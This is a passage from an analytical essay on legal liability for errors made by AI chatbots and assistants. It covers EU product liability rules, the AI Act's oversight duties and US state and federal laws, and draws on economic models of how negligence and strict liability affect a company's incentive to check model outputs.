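Some physical injuries may also fall outside the law, because the recitals state that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The hardware retailer whose chatbot approved mixing bleach with an acidic drain cleaner would cite this case.

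The injured customer can reasonably reply that a chatbot composes the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only carries its author's words. The recitals also provide that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. I expect courts to accept this argument.

### What the claimant has to prove

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The pharmacy's customer does not have to identify a check that the pharmacy failed to run or show that it was affordable, and a pharmacy that checked its outputs carefully can still be liable. Warning customers that the assistant makes mistakes would help the pharmacy less than similar warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

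When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider whether the product failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. The vendor of a guardrail that fails to block an output containing a lethal dose could face the same argument.

The claimant also gets help with evidence. Once she has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may even have to compile new documents for her, such as a summary of its logs. She can then rely on several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut:

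- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctions.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

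These rules weaken the defence that a check would have missed the error anyway. If the defect is that the assistant recommends dangerous doses, the detection rate of the missing checking software is irrelevant. That rate matters only if the claimant describes the defect as the lack of the software, so her lawyer should avoid that description.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be harder for a deployer to use because MITRE and OWASP have described unchecked and false output in public catalogues for years. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by blaming a later software update that it controlled or agreed to, or reduce its liability because an attacker contributed to the harm. It can still argue that the customer was partly at fault.

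### Member states and the deadline

All 27 EU member states must have national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany was among the most advanced of the twelve, and its new act is due to take effect on 9 December, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

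If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for its delay.

The national laws will also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of knowledge, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases.

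The Directive does not change English law. Clyde & Co report the Taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the English strict liability statute, may cover a smart fridge but probably not a standalone AI system. The English customer who took the wrong dose would therefore still have to prove negligence.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims that depend on fault. In February 2025 it announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

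The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Its main provision, Article 4, would have required courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent that damage, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

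This would have suited some failures to check better than others. Skipping a check affects whether the model's output reaches anyone, but not what the model writes. A court might have solved this by treating the "output" as whatever left the deployer's system after any filtering. The preamble also excluded cases in which a person acted on information or advice from an AI system, which would probably have ruled out the claim of the customer with the $800 ticket. The stranger's case fitted better, because the assistant's command cancelled his seat without any human decision.

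Some politicians want to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

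### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act does impose something close to a duty to check on deployers of high-risk systems. Under European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk
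- keep the logs under their control for at least six months

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

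Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If the hospital with the unsupervised triage assistant were in Dublin instead of England, it would eventually have to assign competent people to oversee the assistant, though Article 26 does not state that a nurse must read every decision. The travel company's assistant is not high-risk. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) explains that the main duty for such systems is transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

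National law will determine whether a victim could sue over a breach of Article 26. In Germany, a person who breaks a statute intended to protect others must compensate them under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, even for purely financial loss. In France, breaking a legal duty generally counts as fault.

The Court of Justice has reached different conclusions on whether EU safety rules protect individuals in this sense. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), which concerned defective breast implants, it left to national law the liability of the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, it held that vehicle emissions rules protect individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation. A patient would have a good argument that human oversight exists to protect people like her, but no court can rule on it until the duties apply.

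A breach of Article 26 would probably not trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. That presumption depends on safety requirements for the product, and Article 26 covers how a deployer uses the product.

### California, Texas and Colorado

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule. Utah passed a similar rule in 2024 for claims under its consumer protection laws.

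AB 316 does not establish negligence, so the claimant still has to show what the travel company should have done differently. The company can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the false refund rule or that its vendor was to blame. Courts were already unlikely to accept the defense that AB 316 bars, so the statute may matter most in front of juries. Nguyen and colleagues found that many mock jurors were willing to blame the AI system, and a California judge now has a statutory reason to tell jurors not to.

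The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day, mainly prohibits using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile on generative AI or another recognised framework.

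The Texas protection is much narrower than the safe harbours that scholars have proposed, because it covers the state's penalties but not private negligence claims. Since 2018, Ohio has gone further for cybersecurity by giving companies that follow a recognised framework a defence to tort claims over data breaches. In a negligence case, a Texas defendant could still tell a jury that the legislature endorsed NIST's profile. The claimant could reply that the profile suggests testing answers against known facts, and ask for the company's test results.

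Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act in 2026. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the new law divides liability between developers and deployers according to each one's fault, but only in claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected older applicants, an employer that never reviewed its results could bear a larger share. The law does not apply when a model states a false refund rule.

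### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar faults. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, so failing to check outputs would not alone make it liable as one.

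Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would move costs in the other direction. It would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used their products to serve clients, if the developers had published specified information about the model. The professional would remain responsible for checking its output. Neither bill had become law by December 2026, and both will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

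Other politicians want to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed an override. If it did, the effect on negligence claims would depend on whether the override covered judge-made law or only state laws written specifically for AI.

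There is more support for protecting children. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published on 30 November by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, and to make them test for risks to minors and publish the results. The results would give claimants a record that they now have to obtain through litigation. But a duty of care does little for claimants if the company cannot pay, and Character.AI, the subject of several lawsuits over harm to children, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

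### The travel company under three laws

Suppose the travel company launches its assistant under its own brand in the EU, California and Texas after 8 December 2026. The table compares the claims of the customer with the $800 ticket, the stranger whose seat the assistant cancelled, and the passenger who fell on the aircraft steps after the assistant deleted her wheelchair request.

| Claimant | European Union | California | Texas |
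|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who lost $400 | Outside the Product Liability Directive; possible claim under consumer law | Possible misrepresentation or consumer claim; company cannot blame the AI | Possible consumer claim; the AI statute gives her no claim |
| Stranger who lost $900 | Outside the Directive; depends on national law | Arguable negligence claim; company cannot blame the AI | Negligence claim doubtful |
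| Passenger who was injured | Strict liability if the assistant was defective | Ordinary negligence; company cannot blame the AI | Ordinary negligence |

The passenger gains the most from the EU's new Product Liability Directive because she does not have to prove carelessness or a duty of care. The stranger gains nothing from it. He is more likely to recover his losses in California, because of *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), than in Texas. The Texas Supreme Court strictly applied the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, in *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby Construction* (2014).

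The customer would do best to rely on older consumer statutes. In the EU, companies must compensate consumers harmed by misleading commercial practices. The Court of Justice held in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) that giving wrong information to a single customer can count as a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. Texas and California prohibit telling consumers that a transaction gives them rights it does not, although federal airline law may block lawsuits over fares under these statutes.

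California's version comes closest to making output checking a legal defence. Under section 1784 of the state's Civil Code, a company avoids damages if it proves that the violation was an honest error made despite "reasonable procedures" to prevent it, and if it corrects the problem. The travel company had no such procedures to show the court.

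## What negligence liability does to the incentive to monitor

California's consumer statute gives companies a direct reason to set up checks, because having reasonable procedures is part of a defence. Negligence law should create a similar incentive, since a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1970s and find that negligence liability can lead a company to take the right amount of care, but does not lead it to limit how widely it uses a risky system.

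### Care and scale

The standard model comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), x is a company's spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. At that point, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which is the Hand formula applied to each additional dollar of care.

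Under strict liability, the company pays for both monitoring and harm, so it has an incentive to minimise their total. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it spent less on monitoring than the courts require. If the courts require the level of spending that minimises the total, the company will meet it, because spending less would leave it liable for all the expected harm and spending more would gain it nothing. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of monitoring.

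Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of activity, a distinction Shavell developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The pharmacy chain's medicines assistant shows why. The chain spends 1.2 cents per conversation on checking software and an employee who reads the doubtful conversations, which leaves about 50 cents of expected injury per conversation. Suppose the chain could open the assistant to another 200,000 conversations a year, each of which would save it 30 cents in staff time and benefit nobody else.

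| Per extra conversation | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in staff time | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Cost of checks | 1.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Injuries the chain pays for | 0 | 50 cents |
| Result for the chain | Gains 28.8 cents | Loses 21.2 cents |

The chain runs the same checks under negligence and strict liability, but it expands only under negligence. It then gains $57,600 a year, while its customers suffer $100,000 of injuries.

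A court could prevent this only by treating the expansion itself as careless. Shavell doubts that courts can usually do so, because they would have to work out the ideal amount of the activity. Walters in effect asked a court to do so when he argued that OpenAI should have kept ChatGPT off the market, and he lost.

The gap would matter less if customers knew the risk, because they would avoid a dangerous assistant. Shavell shows that when customers underestimate a risk, they use too much of the product under negligence, because its price leaves out harm the seller isn't liable for. Under strict liability, the price includes that harm. Most workers in the University of Melbourne's survey relied on AI output without evaluating it, so it seems more realistic to assume that customers underestimate the risk.

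### Mistaken courts, empty pockets and silent victims

These results assume that courts set the standard of care correctly. If a court accepted a warning in the chat window as sufficient, a pharmacy that cared only about liability would add the warning and do nothing more, and the full $5 million in expected injuries would remain.

A court could also require too much monitoring. Suppose it required staff to read a fifth of all conversations, which would cost $200,000 and prevent only $70,000 of injuries. The pharmacy would comply, because otherwise it would be liable for the $500,000 of injuries that the cheaper checks miss. But if the court required staff to read every conversation, at a cost of $1 million, the pharmacy would save money by remaining negligent and compensating the injured.

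Companies seldom know in advance what a court will require. According to Shavell, they tend to take too much care if the uncertainty is not too wide, since a little extra care protects them against being wrongly found negligent. Courts also cannot observe every kind of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and the equivalent for a deployer might be how attentively an employee reads flagged conversations. A negligence standard cannot easily cover such things, so companies will tend to neglect them.

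Liability also gives a company less incentive to monitor if it can't pay for the full harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, treats this as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation, along with the chance that injurers will escape suit, administrative costs, and whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk. Suppose a start-up with $200,000 in assets runs a health assistant that has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million injury, and a $30,000 yearly check would remove the risk. The check is worth buying because the expected harm is $100,000 a year. But the start-up can lose only its $200,000, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year and it skips the check.

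Finally, many victims never sue. In Shavell's example, suing over a $100 loss would cost $200. Nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to spend $1 on a precaution that would cut the chance of the loss from 100 percent to 1 percent. The travel company's customers each lose $400, and some never find out that the assistant was wrong. If only one in 25 of them claimed, the company could expect to pay $1,600 a year, less than the $2,000 price of the software. Class actions and cheap tribunals like the one that heard Moffatt's claim make small claims more worthwhile to bring.

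### A model of users who can double-check

Shavell's basic model has one injurer, whereas an AI system has a developer who can improve it and a user who can check it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled both. Two of the three economists work at the University of Barcelona. Their user could be a doctor considering a treatment or an engineer considering a design:

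- The developer decides privately how much to spend on making the system more reliable than the general state of the technology, and sets a price.
- The system recommends for or against a risky course of action. A reliable system is always right, and an unreliable one is right half the time.
- The user can pay to double-check the recommendation. The check exposes an unreliable system with some fixed probability and never raises a false alarm.
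- The user then takes the risky course, which brings a gain but may harm other people, or a safe one. Causing harm also damages the user's reputation.

In one illustration, the risky course brings a gain of 4 but has a 30 percent chance of causing harm of 20 to others and 4 to the user's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 percent of unreliable recommendations. If the user is liable for the harm, the formulas give these choices:

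| Chance that the system is reliable | What a liable user does |
|---|---|
| Below about 14 percent | Takes the safe course |
| About 14 to 89 percent | Double-checks before taking the risky course |
| Above about 89 percent | Follows the recommendation without checking |

These choices are also best for society. If the developer is liable instead, the user in this illustration follows every favourable recommendation without checking. A user with a larger reputation at stake behaves differently and may even check too much or avoid a useful system.

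Making the user liable weakens the developer's incentive to improve reliability. Users cannot see how reliable the system is, so the developer cannot charge more for improving it and invests in reliability only if it would have to pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can be better only where it leads users to check. In their illustration, it produces the better overall result until the technology's reliability reaches about 65 percent. Beyond that, the developer's improvements are worth more than the user's checks.

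On this view, the case for blaming a deployer that did not check should weaken as models improve, but more slowly when the potential harm is greater. If the harm to others in the illustration were 200 instead of 20, a liable user would keep checking until the system was about 99 percent reliable. Checking might therefore stop being worthwhile for a travel company long before it does for a hospital.

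In the model, if users become better at catching errors, the developer may spend less on preventing them, because it expects to pay for fewer. If published test results let everyone see how reliable a system was, developers could charge for reliability, and making the user liable would produce the best result on both sides.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on data. It assumes that both parties can pay and that neither shifts the loss by contract, though developers and deployers often do. Real checks also raise false alarms. User liability in the model is strict, so the user pays even after a careful check.

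### Whether it pays not to look

Suppose a lawyer advises the travel company not to read its assistant's logs. Reading them would reveal false refund rules, and the next customer to receive one could show that the company knew. Claimants could also obtain the logs and any internal report in discovery. Having lawyers commission the report may not keep it secret. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report that its outside lawyers had commissioned.

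Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) examines how liability rules affect a company's incentive to learn about its risks. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), strict liability gives a company the right incentive, because it will pay for the harm and knowing the risks helps it decide where to spend. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts consider the company's decision to learn about its risks as well as its level of care.

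Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can give people a reason not to learn their own risk. Suppose a small pharmacy pays a $5,000 premium because its insurer assumes that its AI assistant is of average safety. A free test would show whether the premium should be $1,000 or $9,000. The test would help the owner choose better precautions, but a cautious owner may skip it to avoid the risk of a $9,000 premium. A large chain has less reason to worry about that risk.

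A company can be negligent for not knowing what a reasonable company would have known, so choosing not to monitor a model doesn't rule out liability. Regulators faulted Rite Aid and TalkTalk partly for failing to look for problems, and missing records counted against a shipping company that never measured the noise on its ships. The EU's new product liability rules go further by requiring courts to presume a product is defective when a company withholds relevant evidence.

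American law also protects a company that fixes the errors it finds. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove that the company had been negligent before it. The travel company could therefore correct its assistant without the correction being treated as an admission of negligence. The rule does not cover the log entries that revealed the error, so a company that reads them and does nothing is in the worst position.

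A company may still be legally safer if it doesn't monitor its model's outputs. Without logs, a claimant may never learn that the company gave thirty other people the same false answer. In American defamation cases brought by public figures, not knowing a statement was false still helps the defendant, because failing to investigate is not by itself reckless. A company that reviewed an invented accusation and released it anyway would be much easier to sue than one that never checked.

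### Becoming the publisher

English defamation law may also penalise companies for checking AI outputs. Mishcon de Reya report the Taskforce's view that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI system's words if someone manually reviews them before release. A company might therefore decide it is safer to release the text unreviewed.

Most deployers would be mistaken to avoid checking outputs in the hope of limiting their liability. A news site that runs AI articles, for example, would gain little by not reading them, because deliberately using AI to publish to the public weighs towards liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* calls liability for such "robo-journalism" seemingly straightforward. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, even a model's developer might be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

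The defamation defences offer little protection to a company that never checks its model's outputs. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects some people who merely help to distribute a statement, but only if they took reasonable care. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that its application to AI output is unclear. They raise the same doubt about the defence for website operators, which assumes that an identifiable person posted the statement.

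The disincentive is more serious for companies on the margin, such as a software vendor that might review a sample of the articles its tool drafts for customers. Without the review, the vendor could argue that its customers were the only publishers. It could reduce the problem by sampling articles after publication, but it would then have to act quickly on anything defamatory it found.

American lawmakers have faced this problem before. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post, partly because the service screened messages for offensive content. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 probably does not cover text written by a company's own model, and Parliament has passed nothing similar for companies that review AI output.

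### Checks for show

A company that fears a lawsuit may buy the check that looks best in court, even if it catches few errors. De Chiara and colleagues show how this could happen in a version of their model where users can escape liability by double-checking. If a user checks and finds nothing, the developer becomes liable for any harm, but a user who finds a problem and goes ahead anyway remains liable.

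Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 injury, a check costs $100, and the activity is safe enough that the user would go ahead whatever the check found. The user avoids damages only when the check finds nothing, so a check that exposes 90 percent of bad recommendations would save $50 in expected damages, less than its price. A check that exposes only 10 percent would save $450, so the user would buy the less effective check.

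A court can avoid rewarding such checks by asking how many errors they catch. To measure this, an expert can run a company's checking software on known false answers, and a company can plant errors in its employees' review queue. Warnings are easier to count, which may be why they were so prominent in *Walters*. AEI points out that the ruling also gives journalists a reason to verify what a chatbot writes, since relying on it could itself be negligent, but a travel company's customers don't have a journalist's training or duty to verify.

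A human reviewer can also be a token check. Suppose the travel company hires one employee to approve 1,000 replies in an eight-hour day. She has 29 seconds for each, and even careful reviewers miss many rare errors. When a false answer gets through, the record shows that she approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here a person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

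In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators said the safety driver at the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The tactic works less well in a civil claim, because an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness. The customer could also argue that the company's own arrangements were negligent, because nobody could review replies properly at that speed. Mills & Reeve list failing to "maintain appropriate human oversight" among the faults that the Taskforce thinks could make a professional negligent, and 29 seconds may be too short for appropriate oversight.

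The tactic is more effective when the human does not work for the company. A vendor can design its tool so that an outside doctor must approve every result, and a travel company can make the customer click "yes". In the mock-juror experiment, participants often shifted some of the blame from the AI system to the user or the victim. A court should therefore ask what the person could realistically have noticed and whether they had the time and authority to stop the output.

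### What happened when the law changed

No study appears to have measured whether the threat of a negligence claim makes companies check AI output. The closest evidence comes from data security. Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal data. The laws were meant to make careless companies fear lawsuits and lost customers, and some let victims sue over late notice.

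Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, collected records of the web server software that 213,810 companies used. Old server software often has known security flaws, so its age indicates how well a company maintains its security. Murciano-Goroff compared companies based in California, which adopted the first data breach disclosure law, with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. The law led Californian companies to use software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer. By one estimate this was a third of a month, though companies with very popular websites moved to software about a month newer. The comparison may understate the law's effect because some companies elsewhere had Californian customers and also had to obey it, but Murciano-Goroff still calls the impact modest.

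In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) used the different dates on which states passed these laws to test whether they reduced breaches between 2005 and 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed, even in states that let residents sue. Losses from identity theft were smaller in the early years, but the effect did not last. Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that the laws were inconsistent and gave the public too little usable information.

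Other researchers have compared the same laws and found significantly fewer breaches, so the question remains open. Kesari (2024) examined identity theft reports since 2000 and concluded that the laws' success depends on their design.

One reason for weak results may be that customers do not punish careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied a large breach at an American retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell. The study covers only one company, but it suggests that a deployer should not count on bad publicity to make its competitors careful.

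Companies seem to respond when a law names a particular measure. Miller and Tucker (2011), as reported by Murciano-Goroff, found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Encryption limits the damage from a breach but does little to prevent one. A safe harbour for output checking might similarly lead companies to adopt whatever check the statute named.

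The best evidence on negligence itself comes from medicine. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where serving soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment but their family members could. When some base hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian care, where everyone could sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of negligence claims therefore seems to have made doctors do more without making patients healthier. Deployers could easily react the same way, adding approvals and warnings without reducing the number of false answers.

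### Insurers

A deployer with liability insurance does not pay most claims itself, which can weaken its incentive to check model outputs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies showing that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets. They add that insurers can raise premiums for customers with poor records, so some of the incentive remains.

Some insurers now avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and defamation and similar wrongs, while a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar wrongs.

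An uninsured pharmacy chain would have to pay for its assistant's mistakes itself, so it would have more reason to check the assistant's outputs. A start-up with few assets might go bankrupt instead, leaving its victims with nothing.

Insurers can also make checking a condition of cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover. A travel company with such a policy would have a reason to measure how often its assistant is wrong, because it would struggle to claim for a decline it hadn't measured.

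Insurers could also sue the software's maker. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, proposes that cyber insurers should compensate victims of security incidents quickly, then recover the money from vendors whose insecure products caused the losses. They would do this through subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim take over its customer's right to sue. Woods teaches at the University of Edinburgh and also works for Coalition, a cyber insurer that could benefit from the proposal.

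He argues that insurers would make effective claimants. They see many incidents, so they can show which products are associated with higher losses, evidence that an individual customer could never collect. They also have teams of lawyers and a reason to fight for a precedent that will help them recover money in later cases. Small losses that would not justify individual lawsuits could become worth pursuing.

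Insurers rarely sue software makers to recover claims they have paid, because software contracts make recovery difficult. Ace American Insurance sued Accellion, the maker of a file transfer product, after paying a customer's claim that included a $2 million ransom and $375,000 in other costs. Accellion replied that the contract limited its liability to the customer's fees of about $42,000, less than 2 percent of the insurer's demand. The parties settled without payment. Many contracts also waive the insurer's right to sue. Woods wants legislators to invalidate these waivers, prevent courts from reducing damages because the victim had insurance, and clarify how insurers and customers share an award.

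His proposal would work only if the law first made vendors liable for more than trivial sums, and it covers only security incidents. If the vendor of the travel company's assistant had failed to encode the hotel summary, the company's cyber insurer could pay the costs of the stolen logins and then pursue the vendor. The false refund rule involved no attacker, so a cyber policy would probably not cover the customer's $400, and the insurer would have nothing to recover from the vendor.
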